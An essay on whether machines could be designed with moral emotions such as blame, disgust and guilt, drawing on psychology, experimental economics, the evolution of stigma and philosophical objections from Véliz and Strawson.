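# Moral Emotions by Design: Could Machines Be Given Blame, Disgust and Stigma, or Something Better?

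## What it would mean to give a machine moral emotions

Moral emotions are emotions that respond to right and wrong conduct, one's own or someone else's, and push people to act on it. Examples include guilt, anger, disgust, compassion and gratitude. Evolution and culture shaped these emotions in humans. A few roboticists have tried to build machine versions of them since at least 2009, and the spread of AI systems that act without supervision has made this work more important in practice.

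Suppose a care robot on a hospital ward sees a nursing assistant slap a patient with dementia who will not let go of the bed rail. One version of the robot checks the event against its list of rules, records the time and the rule number, and goes back to delivering linen. Another version goes to the bed and tells the assistant to stop. It then tells the ward manager and the night staff what it saw, and for weeks it gives less weight to the assistant's reports about patients.

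Both versions detect the same violation, but in the version that objects, the detection also changes what the robot does next, whom it relies on and what other people come to know. People behave like this all the time, even when the wrong does not affect them. In *The Moral Emotions*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2003) contrasts them with vampire bats. A bat that shares blood and gets nothing in return does not warn the other bats, whereas humans spend many hours on gossip that warns others about people who do not reciprocate.

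An engineer could give the logging robot three more rules, telling it to object, lower its trust and notify someone. Whether it would then have something like an emotion depends on how we define emotion and how much of that definition a machine has to meet.

### Haidt's four families

Haidt considers an emotion moral to the degree that it has two features. It can arise in response to events in which the person has no stake, as when people get angry at an injustice they have only read about, and it inclines people to help others or uphold the social order. As a check, he uses *Homo economicus*, an imaginary creature that cares only about its own welfare and would lack roughly those emotions that are moral. Upholding the social order can involve unkind acts, and Haidt also counts emotions that lead to ostracism, shaming and vengeance as moral.

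He sorts the emotions into four families. Contempt, anger and disgust form the family that people feel when they condemn others. People feel anger at an act that seems unfair, and want to get back at the offender or make him put things right. Disgust makes people avoid or expel whatever they find contaminating, and the sense of contamination is hard to remove. People do not want to wear a hated person's sweater even after someone has unravelled and reknitted it. Contempt is cooler, and mainly leads people to treat its target with less warmth and respect afterwards.

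Shame, embarrassment and guilt are the self-conscious emotions. Guilt arises when people believe they have harmed someone, especially someone close to them, and it leads them to apologise, confess and repair the damage. Unlike guilt, which concerns the act, shame concerns the whole self and makes people want to hide. Compassion is the only emotion in the family concerned with other people's suffering. Gratitude and elevation belong to the family concerned with praising others. Elevation is Haidt's word for the warm feeling, and the wish to be better, that people get from seeing a stranger do something generous.

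The choice among these emotions matters for a designer. A robot with something like anger would step in at the bedside, while one with something like disgust would avoid the assistant, and perhaps everything he had handled, leaving the patient no safer.

Blame is not on Haidt's list. To blame an agent is to hold it responsible for a wrong, which people do in how they judge it, feel about it and treat it. The feeling mostly belongs with anger when the wrong is someone else's and with guilt when it is one's own. The judgement takes more than noticing a violation. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz (2015) list what people consider: whether the agent caused the event, whether he meant to, and what he could and should have done instead. In their example, a woman leaves a shop with a T-shirt she has not paid for. About three-quarters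 of people take this to be intentional, but if they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, it no longer looks like theft. The ward robot would likewise have to tell a slap from a hand flung out to catch a falling patient.

Malle and Scheutz point out that people can reach such judgements without much emotion, so a machine might do so as well. But they warn that a robot that states in a flat voice how much blame a man deserves for hitting a child could upset its listeners, who expect some concern or outrage and may take its absence as a fault in the robot.

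### Stigma

Stigma is a social practice that emotions contribute to. In 2001 the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan defined it as several things happening together: people label a difference, link the label to a negative stereotype and separate "us" from "them", and the people labelled lose status and face discrimination. Stigma in this sense requires power. Psychiatric patients may call their doctors cold and arrogant, but they cannot stigmatise them because they lack the power to make the doctors lose status or face discrimination.

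Link, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring Mental Illness Stigma*, thought that this account left out emotion. People who stigmatise are likely to feel anger, irritation, anxiety, pity or fear, and these feelings affect their behaviour. Someone who is anxious around a person with mental illness may speak in an unnaturally calm voice, from which the other person can tell that he is seen as different. Andersen, Varga and Folker (2022), in *On the definition of stigma*, objected that emotional reactions often result from stigma but are not part of its definition. A person with schizophrenia who has come to accept the stereotype may not react emotionally, but society still stigmatises him.

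Their objection concerns the feelings of the people who are excluded. The feelings of those who exclude them may still matter, and Haidt gives a reason to think they matter a good deal. He writes that caste boundaries in India and racial segregation in the American South followed a logic like that of disgust, with higher-status groups keeping their food, baths and drinking fountains separate for fear of contamination.

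The ward robot's warning about one assistant and one slap is not stigma. Even without emotions, the hospital's robots could turn it into stigma by sharing a tag such as "agency worker: unsafe" and attaching it to everyone from the same agency, if managers then stopped hiring those people.

### What "reproduce" can mean

The claim that a machine reproduces guilt can mean that it behaves like a guilty person, that some state inside it has the same function as guilt, that this state works by the same mechanism as human guilt, or that the machine feels guilty. The table applies the four meanings to a care robot that has given a patient the wrong dose of medicine.

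| What the robot shares with a guilty person | What happens after the wrong dose | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outward behaviour | The robot apologises | Observation of what it says and does |
| Function | An internal state rises because the robot's own act did harm; while it stays high, the robot reports the error, helps to correct it and double-checks later doses | A change in conduct when researchers alter the state |
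| Mechanism | The state arises and acts as guilt does in a human brain | A comparison of the two inner organisations |
| Feeling | The robot feels bad about it | Only indicators that depend on some theory of consciousness |

These can occur separately because quite different internal processes can produce the same output. Zare (2026) makes this point in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, which separates questions about the function of emotions from questions about their structure and what they feel like. Even systems with the same structure may not share the same mechanism in the full sense. Zare notes that two systems may have states that stand in the same relations to one another and still differ in material, history and bodily connection.

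Guilt shows how a machine could have the behaviour and the function without the feeling. In Haidt's account, a purely selfish creature holds back when it expects punishment but feels no guilt over a harm that only it knows about. A wrong dose that nobody noticed would therefore be a good test of the care robot. If it apologises only after a complaint, it has the outward behaviour. If its own record of the harm makes it report the error and change its routine, then something in it serves at least part of guilt's function. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* describes similar software for military robots, in which a mathematical model of guilt changes the robot's behaviour so that the event that triggered it is less likely to happen again. Arkin and Patrick Ulam tested the software in simulation. Arkin does not claim that the robot feels anything. The mechanism is different too, since human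 guilt seems to grow out of close relationships and the attachment system, and the software has neither.

Writers disagree about how much a state must do to count as an emotion. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, set a fairly demanding standard. An emotion must interpret a situation in context and reorganise processing across several systems, including attention, decision speed and readiness to act. A single variable that makes a robot check doses twice would fall well short. But they don't require a biological body or conscious feeling. In their view, a crowd under threat can have collective fear because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up as a group. Other writers hold that an emotion must be felt.

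### What "adaptive" can mean

"Adaptive" has three meanings that are easily confused. In biology, an adaptive trait helps its bearer survive or reproduce. People also call a trait adaptive when it helps a group cooperate. Engineers usually mean that a system adjusts well to new conditions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) uses the word in this last sense when it describes an autonomous agent as one that can adapt to changes in its environment without human help.

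A robot on the ward can easily be adaptive in one sense without being adaptive in the others. A robot that never reports anybody may please the managers who buy robots, and if it does, the manufacturer will make thousands more. A robot that always sides with the staff may help them cooperate, even in covering up the slap. One that quickly picks up the habits of each new ward adjusts very well, but on a neglectful ward it will learn neglect. All three are adaptive in some sense, but on the evening of the slap each serves the patient less well than the robot that objects.

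The same gap exists in humans. Haidt follows the economist Robert Frank in treating moral emotions as commitment devices: they hold people to strategies that benefit them over repeated dealings, even when a strategy seems to be against their interests at the moment. What benefits the individual then largely benefits the group too, but neither benefit makes the result good. Disgust protects people from spoiled food, but it also leads them to condemn others for what they are as well as for what they do. Haidt observes that attempts to keep gay people out of schools and jobs may strike most of his readers as immoral, but that the people behind them often have moral motives. In this sense, calling an emotion "moral" does not imply approval of it. Anyone who says that designed values would be morally better than evolved ones has to name a standard other than survival, cooperation or flexibility.

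### How values get into a machine

Programmers can write values down as rules, which takes more than making a machine behave well. A cash machine reports balances honestly, but only because its programmers specified which number it displays. Swoboda and Lauwaert take this example from the philosopher James Moor, who reserved the term "explicit" moral agent for a machine with an internal representation of morality. Such a machine can rank its options by how honest or harmful they are. Malle and Scheutz describe a usable set of norms as one that varies with place, role and time of day, changes as people's expectations change, and has layers, from "don't eat with your fingers" through politeness to the elderly up to respect. In 2015 they thought this feasible for a limited setting such as home care for old people. Anyone can inspect written rules, but they give the robot no guidance in a case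 that its programmers did not foresee.

Developers can also use a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent learns by trial and error to prefer the actions that bring the most reward. If the reward doesn't reflect morality, the agent has no reason to act morally. In one text adventure that Swoboda and Lauwaert discuss, an agent trained on game achievements has reason to shoot an antagonist because killing him counts as one. One remedy is an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores how immoral each available action is. The higher the score, the lower the reward the agent expects from that action. In Swoboda and Lauwaert's illustration, putting a book back on the shelf scores −1 and smuggling it out of the shop scores +2. When Pan and colleagues tried this in 2023 on 134 text adventures, the agent with a conscience behaved better than the one without it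 in ten categories of wrongdoing but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suspect the reason is that the conscience had learned from examples that did not clearly mark white lies as wrong.

Language models learn by predicting text, then go through further training to act as assistants or agents. They take in values from what people have written. Developers choose the text and the further training, but nobody chooses each value individually. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training pushes these models to act like a character with human traits, and that they may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology, including emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), reports internal representations of emotion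 concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these amount to functional emotions. Human text contains contempt and prejudice as well as kindness, so by this route evolved values can enter a machine whose developers meant to install only values they chose. The routes also mix in practice. A developer can instruct a language model in writing not to lie, steal or harm others, and the model interprets those instructions in light of everything else it has learned.

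### Two questions and the evidence for them

Can an artificial agent have motivations that serve the same functions as guilt, anger and disgust? Could values chosen by designers be better than those produced by evolution, or more adaptive in any of the three senses? The answers are largely independent. Engineers might copy human disgust and later wish they hadn't, or they might find that a machine can behave well without anything resembling an emotion.

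Research on human psychology bears on both, since designers can learn from it what the emotions do and where they misfire. They cannot learn from it whether evolution found the only workable arrangement, because all the research subjects share that arrangement. Philosophers can work out what would count as guilt or blame in a machine and by what standard one set of values is better than another, but they cannot settle by argument whether a given design works. Design proposals make the task specific and tend to show which component nobody yet knows how to build.

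In a simulation, researchers can give guilt to some agents and withhold it from others, then see whether cooperation survives. The result holds for the payoffs and rules they chose, but may not hold in a hospital. Experiments with robots mostly measure how people respond to them. Malle and Scheutz cite studies in which people readily blamed a robot that had broken a norm. Such findings help designers predict how people on a hospital ward will react, but don't show what is happening inside the robot. Language models allow a more direct test of function, because researchers can turn an internal state up or down and see whether the model's conduct changes, though this cannot establish whether the model feels anything.

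## What blame, disgust and stigma do in humans

Anyone building a machine version of blame, disgust or stigma needs to know what the human version consists of and what it achieves. Psychologists have worked out in some detail how people come to blame someone, and economists have measured what happens when group members can punish one another. It is harder to establish why humans have these responses.

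### How people come to blame someone

Blaming a person is different from calling an action wrong. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, illustrate the difference with a woman who objected to sex between men. She told researchers that she did not blame the men but still had a moral problem with what they did. Blame also differs from anger. People get angry at bad weather, and they can be angry with a friend without knowing why, but someone who blames a friend has to be able to say what for and on what grounds.

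Blame can damage a person's standing, so communities expect the blamer to point to facts that others can check about what the person did, meant and could have avoided. Malle and colleagues call these grounds "warrant", and think the expectation also keeps people's private judgements closer to the evidence.

Their "path model" sets out the order in which people normally use the information:

1. The observer notices an event that breaks a norm.
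2. The observer works out whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be sad or angry but has no one to blame.
3. The observer judges whether that agent acted intentionally.
4. If the agent acted intentionally, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence reduces blame, and revenge increases it. If the agent did not act intentionally, the observer considers whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have.

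Most people who read only the sentence "Eric broke Monica's arm" assume it was an accident. They would then want to know whether Eric should have been more careful and whether he could have avoided the injury. If they learn that he did it on purpose, whether he could have avoided it no longer matters much, and the blame depends on why he did it.

Malle and colleagues tested this order by telling people about something bad that had happened and letting them ask anything they liked before deciding who or what was to blame. People who knew only about the event mostly asked about its cause. Once they knew that someone had caused it, they asked about intention, and once they knew that the act was intentional, they asked about reasons. When the researchers instead offered particular pieces of information, people accepted them in the same pattern, even with only two seconds to decide. In another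 experiment, people took longer to revise their judgement of someone like Eric when they learned his reason, which implied that he had meant to do it, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. These results fit the model well, but the group that proposed the model also ran the tests of it as a whole, and the participants were judging short descriptions of strangers.

People need little emotion to notice a moral violation. Psychopaths, who do not respond emotionally to other people's distress, can still recognise moral violations and tell them apart from breaches of convention. So can patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Psychopaths are a little like the ward robot that logs the slap and carries on delivering linen, because they know the norms but do not care about them.

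People often skip steps in judging blame because they already assume the answer. They may know that a colleague tends to be reckless, or believe that members of a rival group always mean harm. In one study that Malle and colleagues cite, people who saw rape as a sexual act rather than an act of violence attributed more of the cause to the victim. A machine that followed the same steps would blame unfairly too if its assumptions about groups were unfair.

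Some psychologists doubt that people reach blame by weighing evidence. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that people evaluate a harmful event spontaneously and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. In an earlier experiment of his, people read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. Although his reason for speeding did not affect how the accident happened, they considered him more of a cause of it if he wanted to hide cocaine from his parents than if he wanted to hide an anniversary present for them.

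Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, tried to accommodate both the view that people judge an agent's mind before blaming them and the view that blame comes first. In their 2014 paper, they noted that researchers had trouble replicating early findings that people assign more blame simply because an outcome is severe. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggested in reply that people may go back and forth between judging blame, causes and what might have happened instead.

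Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, present their own research as a possible exception to standard models of blame. The path model can describe how people who think about what a rape victim could have done differently come to judge the attack more preventable and blame her more. But it does not explain why they look at her conduct in the first place, when the rapist has plainly broken a norm. The laboratory tests don't settle this either, because they show how people ask questions when they know almost nothing about a case, and a wish to blame may have more influence when people already dislike someone.

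### What punishment does for a group

Blame can correct other people's behaviour only if someone expresses it. Economists measure what happens when people act on blame using a social dilemma called the public goods game. In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who put in nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute fully, that player gets 44 and the contributors get 24 each. A player earns more by contributing less, whatever the others do.

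In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (1999) added a stage to the public goods game that let players see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings. People punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard, even though a player interested only in money would never pay to punish.

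In the version that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. The experimenters formed new groups after every round so that no two players met again. *Punish or perish* (Sigmund, 2007) summarises the results of this experiment and an earlier one. Players contributed an average of slightly over 50% of their endowment without punishment and close to 60% with it. Over the course of the game, contributions fell when players could not punish and rose to almost 100% when they could. Punishing a free rider might improve his behaviour, but only people in his later groups would benefit, so researchers call it altruistic punishment.

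Punishing also costs both the punisher and the target money. Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it. Punishment should pay off only later, when most people contribute and the threat of punishment is enough. Players also use cheaper methods if they have them. In another experiment he describes, players could refuse to help free riders in a separate game, and refusing cost them nothing. They then used costly punishment less often but aimed it more precisely at free riders.

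Fehr and Gächter thought that anger drove the punishment. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reviews the evidence, most of which supports their view. People who punish often report anger and show physical signs of arousal, and people punish more when experimenters have made them angry. In one study it describes, anger at unfairness, and not just the perception of unfairness, triggered punishment.

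Outside the laboratory the connection looks weaker. In a survey for *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, 510 people rated how much a small or a large violation would bother them. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ratings averaged 1.96 for the small violation and 2.19 for the large one. But in the paper's field experiment, people did not punish the large violation more. Unlike players in a computer laboratory, someone on a street or in a station faces a stranger who may hit back.

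### Cities where people punish cooperators

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students were similar in age and came from middle- or upper-middle-class families. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each deduction point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Players never learned who had punished them.

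Average contributions in six of the cities, out of a possible 20 tokens, were:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish detectably raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities. Students in Melbourne, who contributed the least of all when they could not punish, contributed nearly three times as much when they could. In Muscat and Athens, the option made almost no difference.

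Much of the difference came from whom people punished. The cities varied only modestly in how harshly people punished those who had contributed less than the punisher. But in some cities, people also punished those who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, sometimes just as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities with more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.90. It also seemed to make ordinary punishment less effective. In cities where it was common, low contributors raised their contributions less after being punished, perhaps because they expected punishment whatever they did.

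Revenge probably explains some antisocial punishment. Players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, and since they could not see who had punished them, they would naturally have suspected the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including resentment of people who make others look bad, a wish to come out ahead, and pressure on everyone to behave alike. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations across a small number of countries, mostly with one group of students each, so they don't show that weak rule of law causes people to punish cooperators. But the games had the same rules everywhere, and the outcomes still differed greatly.

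Punishment can also keep harmful norms in place. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* found this in a game where contributing was inefficient for the group. So a machine that punished people for not acting like those around them would not necessarily make them more cooperative.

### Commitment or side-taking?

Costly punishment is an evolutionary puzzle. People who contribute but leave the punishing to others, whom Sigmund calls second-order exploiters, do better than the punishers because they get the benefits without the losses that punishing brings. If selection favours whoever does best, they should slowly replace the punishers, leaving nothing to hold back the free riders. Punishing second-order exploiters as well would only recreate the problem, because people could leave that punishment to others too. Experiments have also not found good evidence that people punish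 them.

The economist Robert Frank explained moral emotions as commitment devices in *Passions within Reason* (1988), and Haidt follows him. Suppose Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase, and going to court to get it back would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the theft go, and if Smith knows this, he will steal the briefcase. But if Smith expects Jones to be angry enough to sue, he will leave the briefcase alone. Suing would lose Jones $100, but he seldom has to do it because Smith can predict his anger. Guilt works in a similar way. Someone who would feel bad about cheating, even when nobody could find out, makes a better business partner and may get more offers.

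For this to work, the emotion has to be hard to override and other people have to be able to recognise it. If Jones could calm down whenever his anger worked against his interests, Smith would have no reason to worry. Nobody would take signs of anger or honesty seriously if anyone could fake them convincingly. Frank pointed to blushing and to facial expressions that few people can produce at will. He also reported experiments in which students talked for half an hour and then predicted, better than chance, who would cheat in a two-person social dilemma. Such predictions can still often be wrong, and a good actor gains more the more people trust the signs. These signs would be especially hard to trust in robots, because a programmer can make one look angry or sorry without changing anything else about it.

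Frank's theory fits experiments in which people punish strangers they will never meet again, because an emotion that disappeared whenever it didn't benefit a person could not commit them to anything. But the theory fits such punishment almost as well whether or not anyone is watching, so these experiments test it only weakly.

Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban explain condemnation from the bystander's point of view rather than the victim's. In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), they argue that it helps bystanders coordinate when they may have to take sides in a quarrel. If everyone backs the stronger party, they avoid a fight but give power to a bully. If they back their own friends and relatives, they avoid that but can split into equal camps, making the fight longer and more damaging. If they side against whoever did something that everyone recognises as wrong, most people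 end up on the same side, and it need not always be the side of the powerful. For this to work, they have to agree on which acts count as wrong, much as drivers have to agree on which side of the road to use.

This theory explains why people condemn acts that harm nobody, why they care so much whether others agree with them, and why moral rules differ widely between societies, all of which Frank's theory leaves unexplained. It also has the gloomy implication that a rule can coordinate bystanders very well without benefiting anyone. But it does less to explain guilt over something nobody else knows about, and it has trouble with the anonymous punishment games, in which players cannot form sides or see who punished whom. Both theories may be partly right, since Frank's mainly concerns the people in a dispute and this one mainly concerns the people around them.

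### Three kinds of disgust

Researchers are more confident about what disgust is for, at least when its object is rotten or dirty. Tybur, in *Cultural and biological evolutionary perspectives on disgust*, writes that nearly all agree that disgust at vomit or a maggot-filled carcass evolved to keep people away from pathogens. PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, lists a web survey in which over 40,000 people rated photographs. People in every region found pictures suggesting disease more disgusting than similar pictures that did not. Participants also found strangers' bodily fluids more disgusting than those of close relatives.

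People call other things disgusting too. Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius (2009), in *Microbes, Mating, and Morality*, divided disgust into pathogen, sexual and moral kinds and examined the division in four studies. Their questionnaire asks people how disgusting they find things such as stepping in dog mess, hearing two strangers have sex, and shoplifting a sweet.

In *Disgust*, Tybur, Lieberman, Kurzban and DeScioli (2013) give each kind of disgust a different evolved function. Pathogen disgust keeps people away from infection. Sexual disgust steers them away from poor partners for having children, such as a brother or sister. Moral disgust helps people coordinate condemnation, which fits DeScioli and Kurzban's other work. A person who shows disgust at a theft lets others know he condemns it, at less risk than if he confronted the thief in anger.

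According to Emotion Researcher's *Evaluating distinct evolutionary theories of disgust*, an older theory holds that disgust serves to avoid pathogens, suppress reminders that humans are animals, keep social groups distinct and protect the social order.

Some people doubt that moral disgust is really disgust. A man who says that tax fraud disgusts him probably does not feel sick, and may be willing to eat lunch with the fraudster. He may just mean that he is angry. To test this, Hanah Chapman and colleagues, in *In Bad Taste* (2009), recorded the activity of the muscle that raises the upper lip. It contracted when people tasted something bitter or looked at photographs of contamination, and also when they received unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

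Edward Royzman and Kurzban were not convinced, arguing in *Minding the Metaphor* (2011) that people may use a disgusted face as they use the word, to tell others that they disapprove. A raised lip alone does not show whether someone feels disgust or is only expressing disapproval. Better evidence would be that people treat the wrongdoer as a source of contamination, as they do when they refuse to wear a hated person's sweater. Some moral offences produce this reaction, but many of these, such as cannibalism and incest, also involve the body. It is less clear whether ordinary cheating and theft produce it.

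Lieberman, Billingsley and Patrick (2018), in *Consumption, contact and copulation*, described disgust as the output of programmes that evolved to guide what we eat, what we touch and whom we have sex with. Morality is not on that list, although Lieberman also co-wrote the 2013 paper. Even proponents of an evolved moral disgust do not always count it as a separate kind, apparently because the evidence for it is not strong enough.

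### Where stigma may come from

Contamination matters for stigma because people can treat a whole category of others as if they were infectious. Robert Kurzban and Mark Leary proposed in *Evolutionary Origins of Stigmatization* (2001) that stigma comes from several psychological systems that evolved to exclude people for different reasons. They focus less on how a mark spoils a person's identity than on which social contacts other people refuse.

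They suggested that some exclusion helps people avoid poor partners for cooperation, such as those who cheat, behave unpredictably or have nothing to give in return. This could explain why people so often avoid those who are homeless, and why they avoid those with a criminal record or a history of mental illness. Other exclusion helps a group exploit outsiders. Members who can recognise one another by language, religion or skin colour can share benefits among themselves and take land, labour or status from everyone else. A third kind comes from avoiding parasites. People keep away from those with sores or an unusual appearance, including many who could not infect anyone.

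If these sources are separate, the stigma they produce should take different forms. People should avoid cooperating with bad partners but still be willing to touch them or sit beside them. A group that exploits outsiders would want to keep them close enough to work, as slaveholders did. People should avoid the bodies and belongings of anyone who seems infectious. In practice the sources mix. Haidt saw a logic like that of disgust in the segregation of the American South, but many Black people cooked in white people's kitchens. White people feared contamination very selectively, and they also exploited the people they kept apart.

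Parasite avoidance is especially likely to target people who aren't infectious. Tybur and Lieberman (2015), in *Pathogen avoidance*, note that people can't see pathogens, so they rely on signs that tend to accompany them and often treat harmless things as dangerous. People therefore avoid those with birthmarks or healed burns, even though this protects nobody. They can also learn what to avoid by watching what disgusts others.

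Stigma can do serious harm to the people it is attached to. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), the sociologist Devah Pager sent matched pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. Among white applicants, 34% got a callback when they presented no criminal record and 17% when they presented one. Among Black applicants, the figures were 14% and 5%. The records were fictitious, so none of the men had committed the crimes they reported. White applicants with a record did slightly better than Black applicants without one, which is hard to explain by employers' wish to avoid unreliable partners.

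Kurzban and Leary's account helps explain why people in a community usually agree on whom to exclude. But it mostly leaves out power, which Link and Phelan consider necessary for stigma. A tendency to avoid strangers harms them much more when the people who have it own most of the houses and run most of the businesses.

### What evolution explains and what people learn

To show that a response is an adaptation, researchers need more than a story about how it could have helped human ancestors. They cannot observe those ancestors, and the response may instead be learned or a side effect of something else. The inference is stronger when a theory predicts a specific pattern that other theories do not, and researchers then find that pattern in many societies.

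Pathogen disgust does well by this standard. People find relatives' bodily fluids less disgusting than strangers', a detail that a theory of infection predicts, since close relatives living together already share many germs. Even so, Tybur, Çınar and colleagues (2018), in *Why do people vary in disgust*, point out that researchers have measured in great detail how people's sensitivity to disgust differs, but have done much less to explain the differences and even less to test those explanations against data.

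*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports ultimatum and third-party punishment games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. In third-party punishment, an onlooker pays to punish someone who has treated another person unfairly. Some people in every population paid to punish, which suggests that humans share the capacity. But their willingness varied a lot, and in several populations people also punished offers that were too generous. What people consider fair varies too. In modern societies, according to Sigmund, about two-thirds of offers in the ultimatum game are between 40% and 50% of the sum. Among the Machiguenga of the Amazon, the average was 26%.

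One adaptationist explanation of why people punish strangers is that they are making a mistake. In the small groups of the past, someone who let a cheat go unpunished would probably meet him again, and the emotions that evolved there may not adjust to a laboratory where nobody meets twice. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, argued instead that the evidence suggests "strong reciprocity", which means repaying gifts and punishing unfairness even when it brings no return, is adaptive. Gintis, Bowles and colleagues (2003), in *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans*, also rejected the mistake explanation. The dispute depends partly on how often ancestral humans dealt with people they would never see again, and nobody has a direct record of that.

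Cultural-learning accounts put more weight on what people learn from others. Voiklis and Malle describe norms, and practices such as blame, praise and apology, as tools that societies developed and have to teach. People may copy successful people or the majority, and groups with useful norms may grow or be copied by other groups. *The nature of human altruism* (2003) concluded that explanations based on genes alone miss important patterns of altruism, and recommended theories in which genes and culture evolve together.

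Learning explains the differences between the 16 cities better than genes do. The students had similar backgrounds and played the same game, but they had grown up with different expectations of other people and of the law. Learning also explains how a stigma can weaken in a few decades, far too fast for genetic change, as the stigma of divorce has in many countries. Cultural accounts explain less well why people everywhere learn norms so readily, or why breaking one makes others angry. Voiklis and Malle suggest that an early preference for those who help others over those who hinder them may help children learn norms.

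Most plausibly, evolution gave humans the capacity for anger, disgust and social exclusion, and culture determines much of what triggers them. Anyone who wants a machine to copy human blame therefore has to decide whose blame to copy. A machine trained on how the students in Boston punished one another would mostly have learned to punish free riders, while one trained on the students in Athens would also have learned to punish the people who gave the most.

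## Arguments over whether a designed machine can have moral emotions at all

Suppose the developers of the ward robot have decided whose blame it should copy, and the robot now objects when it sees an assistant slap a patient. Some philosophers would still deny that it blames the assistant, arguing that it feels nothing. Others would say that whatever it has in place of anger belongs to the people who installed it. If the robot did feel guilt or shame, its developers would have built something that can suffer.

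### No feeling, no moral emotion

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, carries the idea over to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect vulnerable people, and might also threaten and betray them, without ever feeling empathy, remorse or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects. They affect who gets a job and who goes to jail, but there is nothing it is like to be one. She concludes that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents. Applied to moral emotions, her argument goes like this:

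1. To have a moral emotion, an agent must understand what it means to harm or help someone, and must care about it.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand and care in this way.
3. Machines do not feel pleasure or pain.
4. So machines do not have moral emotions.

To support the second premise, Véliz imagines a woman who asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. A person who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, because she knows what other pains are like. People also use this knowledge when they decide what to do, and may flinch at the thought of injuring someone. A machine without this knowledge would have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. Véliz follows David Hume, who held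 that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act.

She admits she cannot prove the third premise, but says she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either. In her view, anyone who thinks algorithms feel has to supply the evidence. She suspects that feeling may depend on having a body like ours, with a heart that speeds up and skin that sweats, and she leaves open that robots might one day feel. So her argument applies only to machines that do not feel, whether or not somebody designed them.

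One of her contrasts between people and algorithms is less convincing now than when she made it. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it differently. Users now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers. She could reply that the models only behave as though the reasons mattered to them, but then her argument would depend entirely on whether a model can feel.

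### Resentment as part of a relationship

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gives a different reason for doubting that a machine could blame anyone. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he points out how much people care about one another's attitudes. If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the injured person will resent the contempt much more. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, describes the wider class of "reactive attitudes" as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show towards one another and themselves. The class includes gratitude, forgiveness and guilt.

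Strawson separates two kinds of plea that reduce resentment. "He didn't realise" and "he was pushed" excuse a particular injury, but we still treat the person as someone we could resent on another occasion. "He's only a child" invites us to stop expecting of him what we expect of adults. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We may fear, pity, fight or even love him, but we can only pretend to quarrel with him.

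Most people take the objective attitude to robots. If a linen robot runs over a nurse's foot, the hospital calls an engineer. The nurse may swear at the robot, but she does not think it owed her more consideration. The same difficulty arises when the robot is supposed to resent someone. To resent the assistant's indifference to a patient, the robot would have to expect goodwill from people and be able to accept an excuse or forgive. A rule that lowers its trust in him involves none of this.

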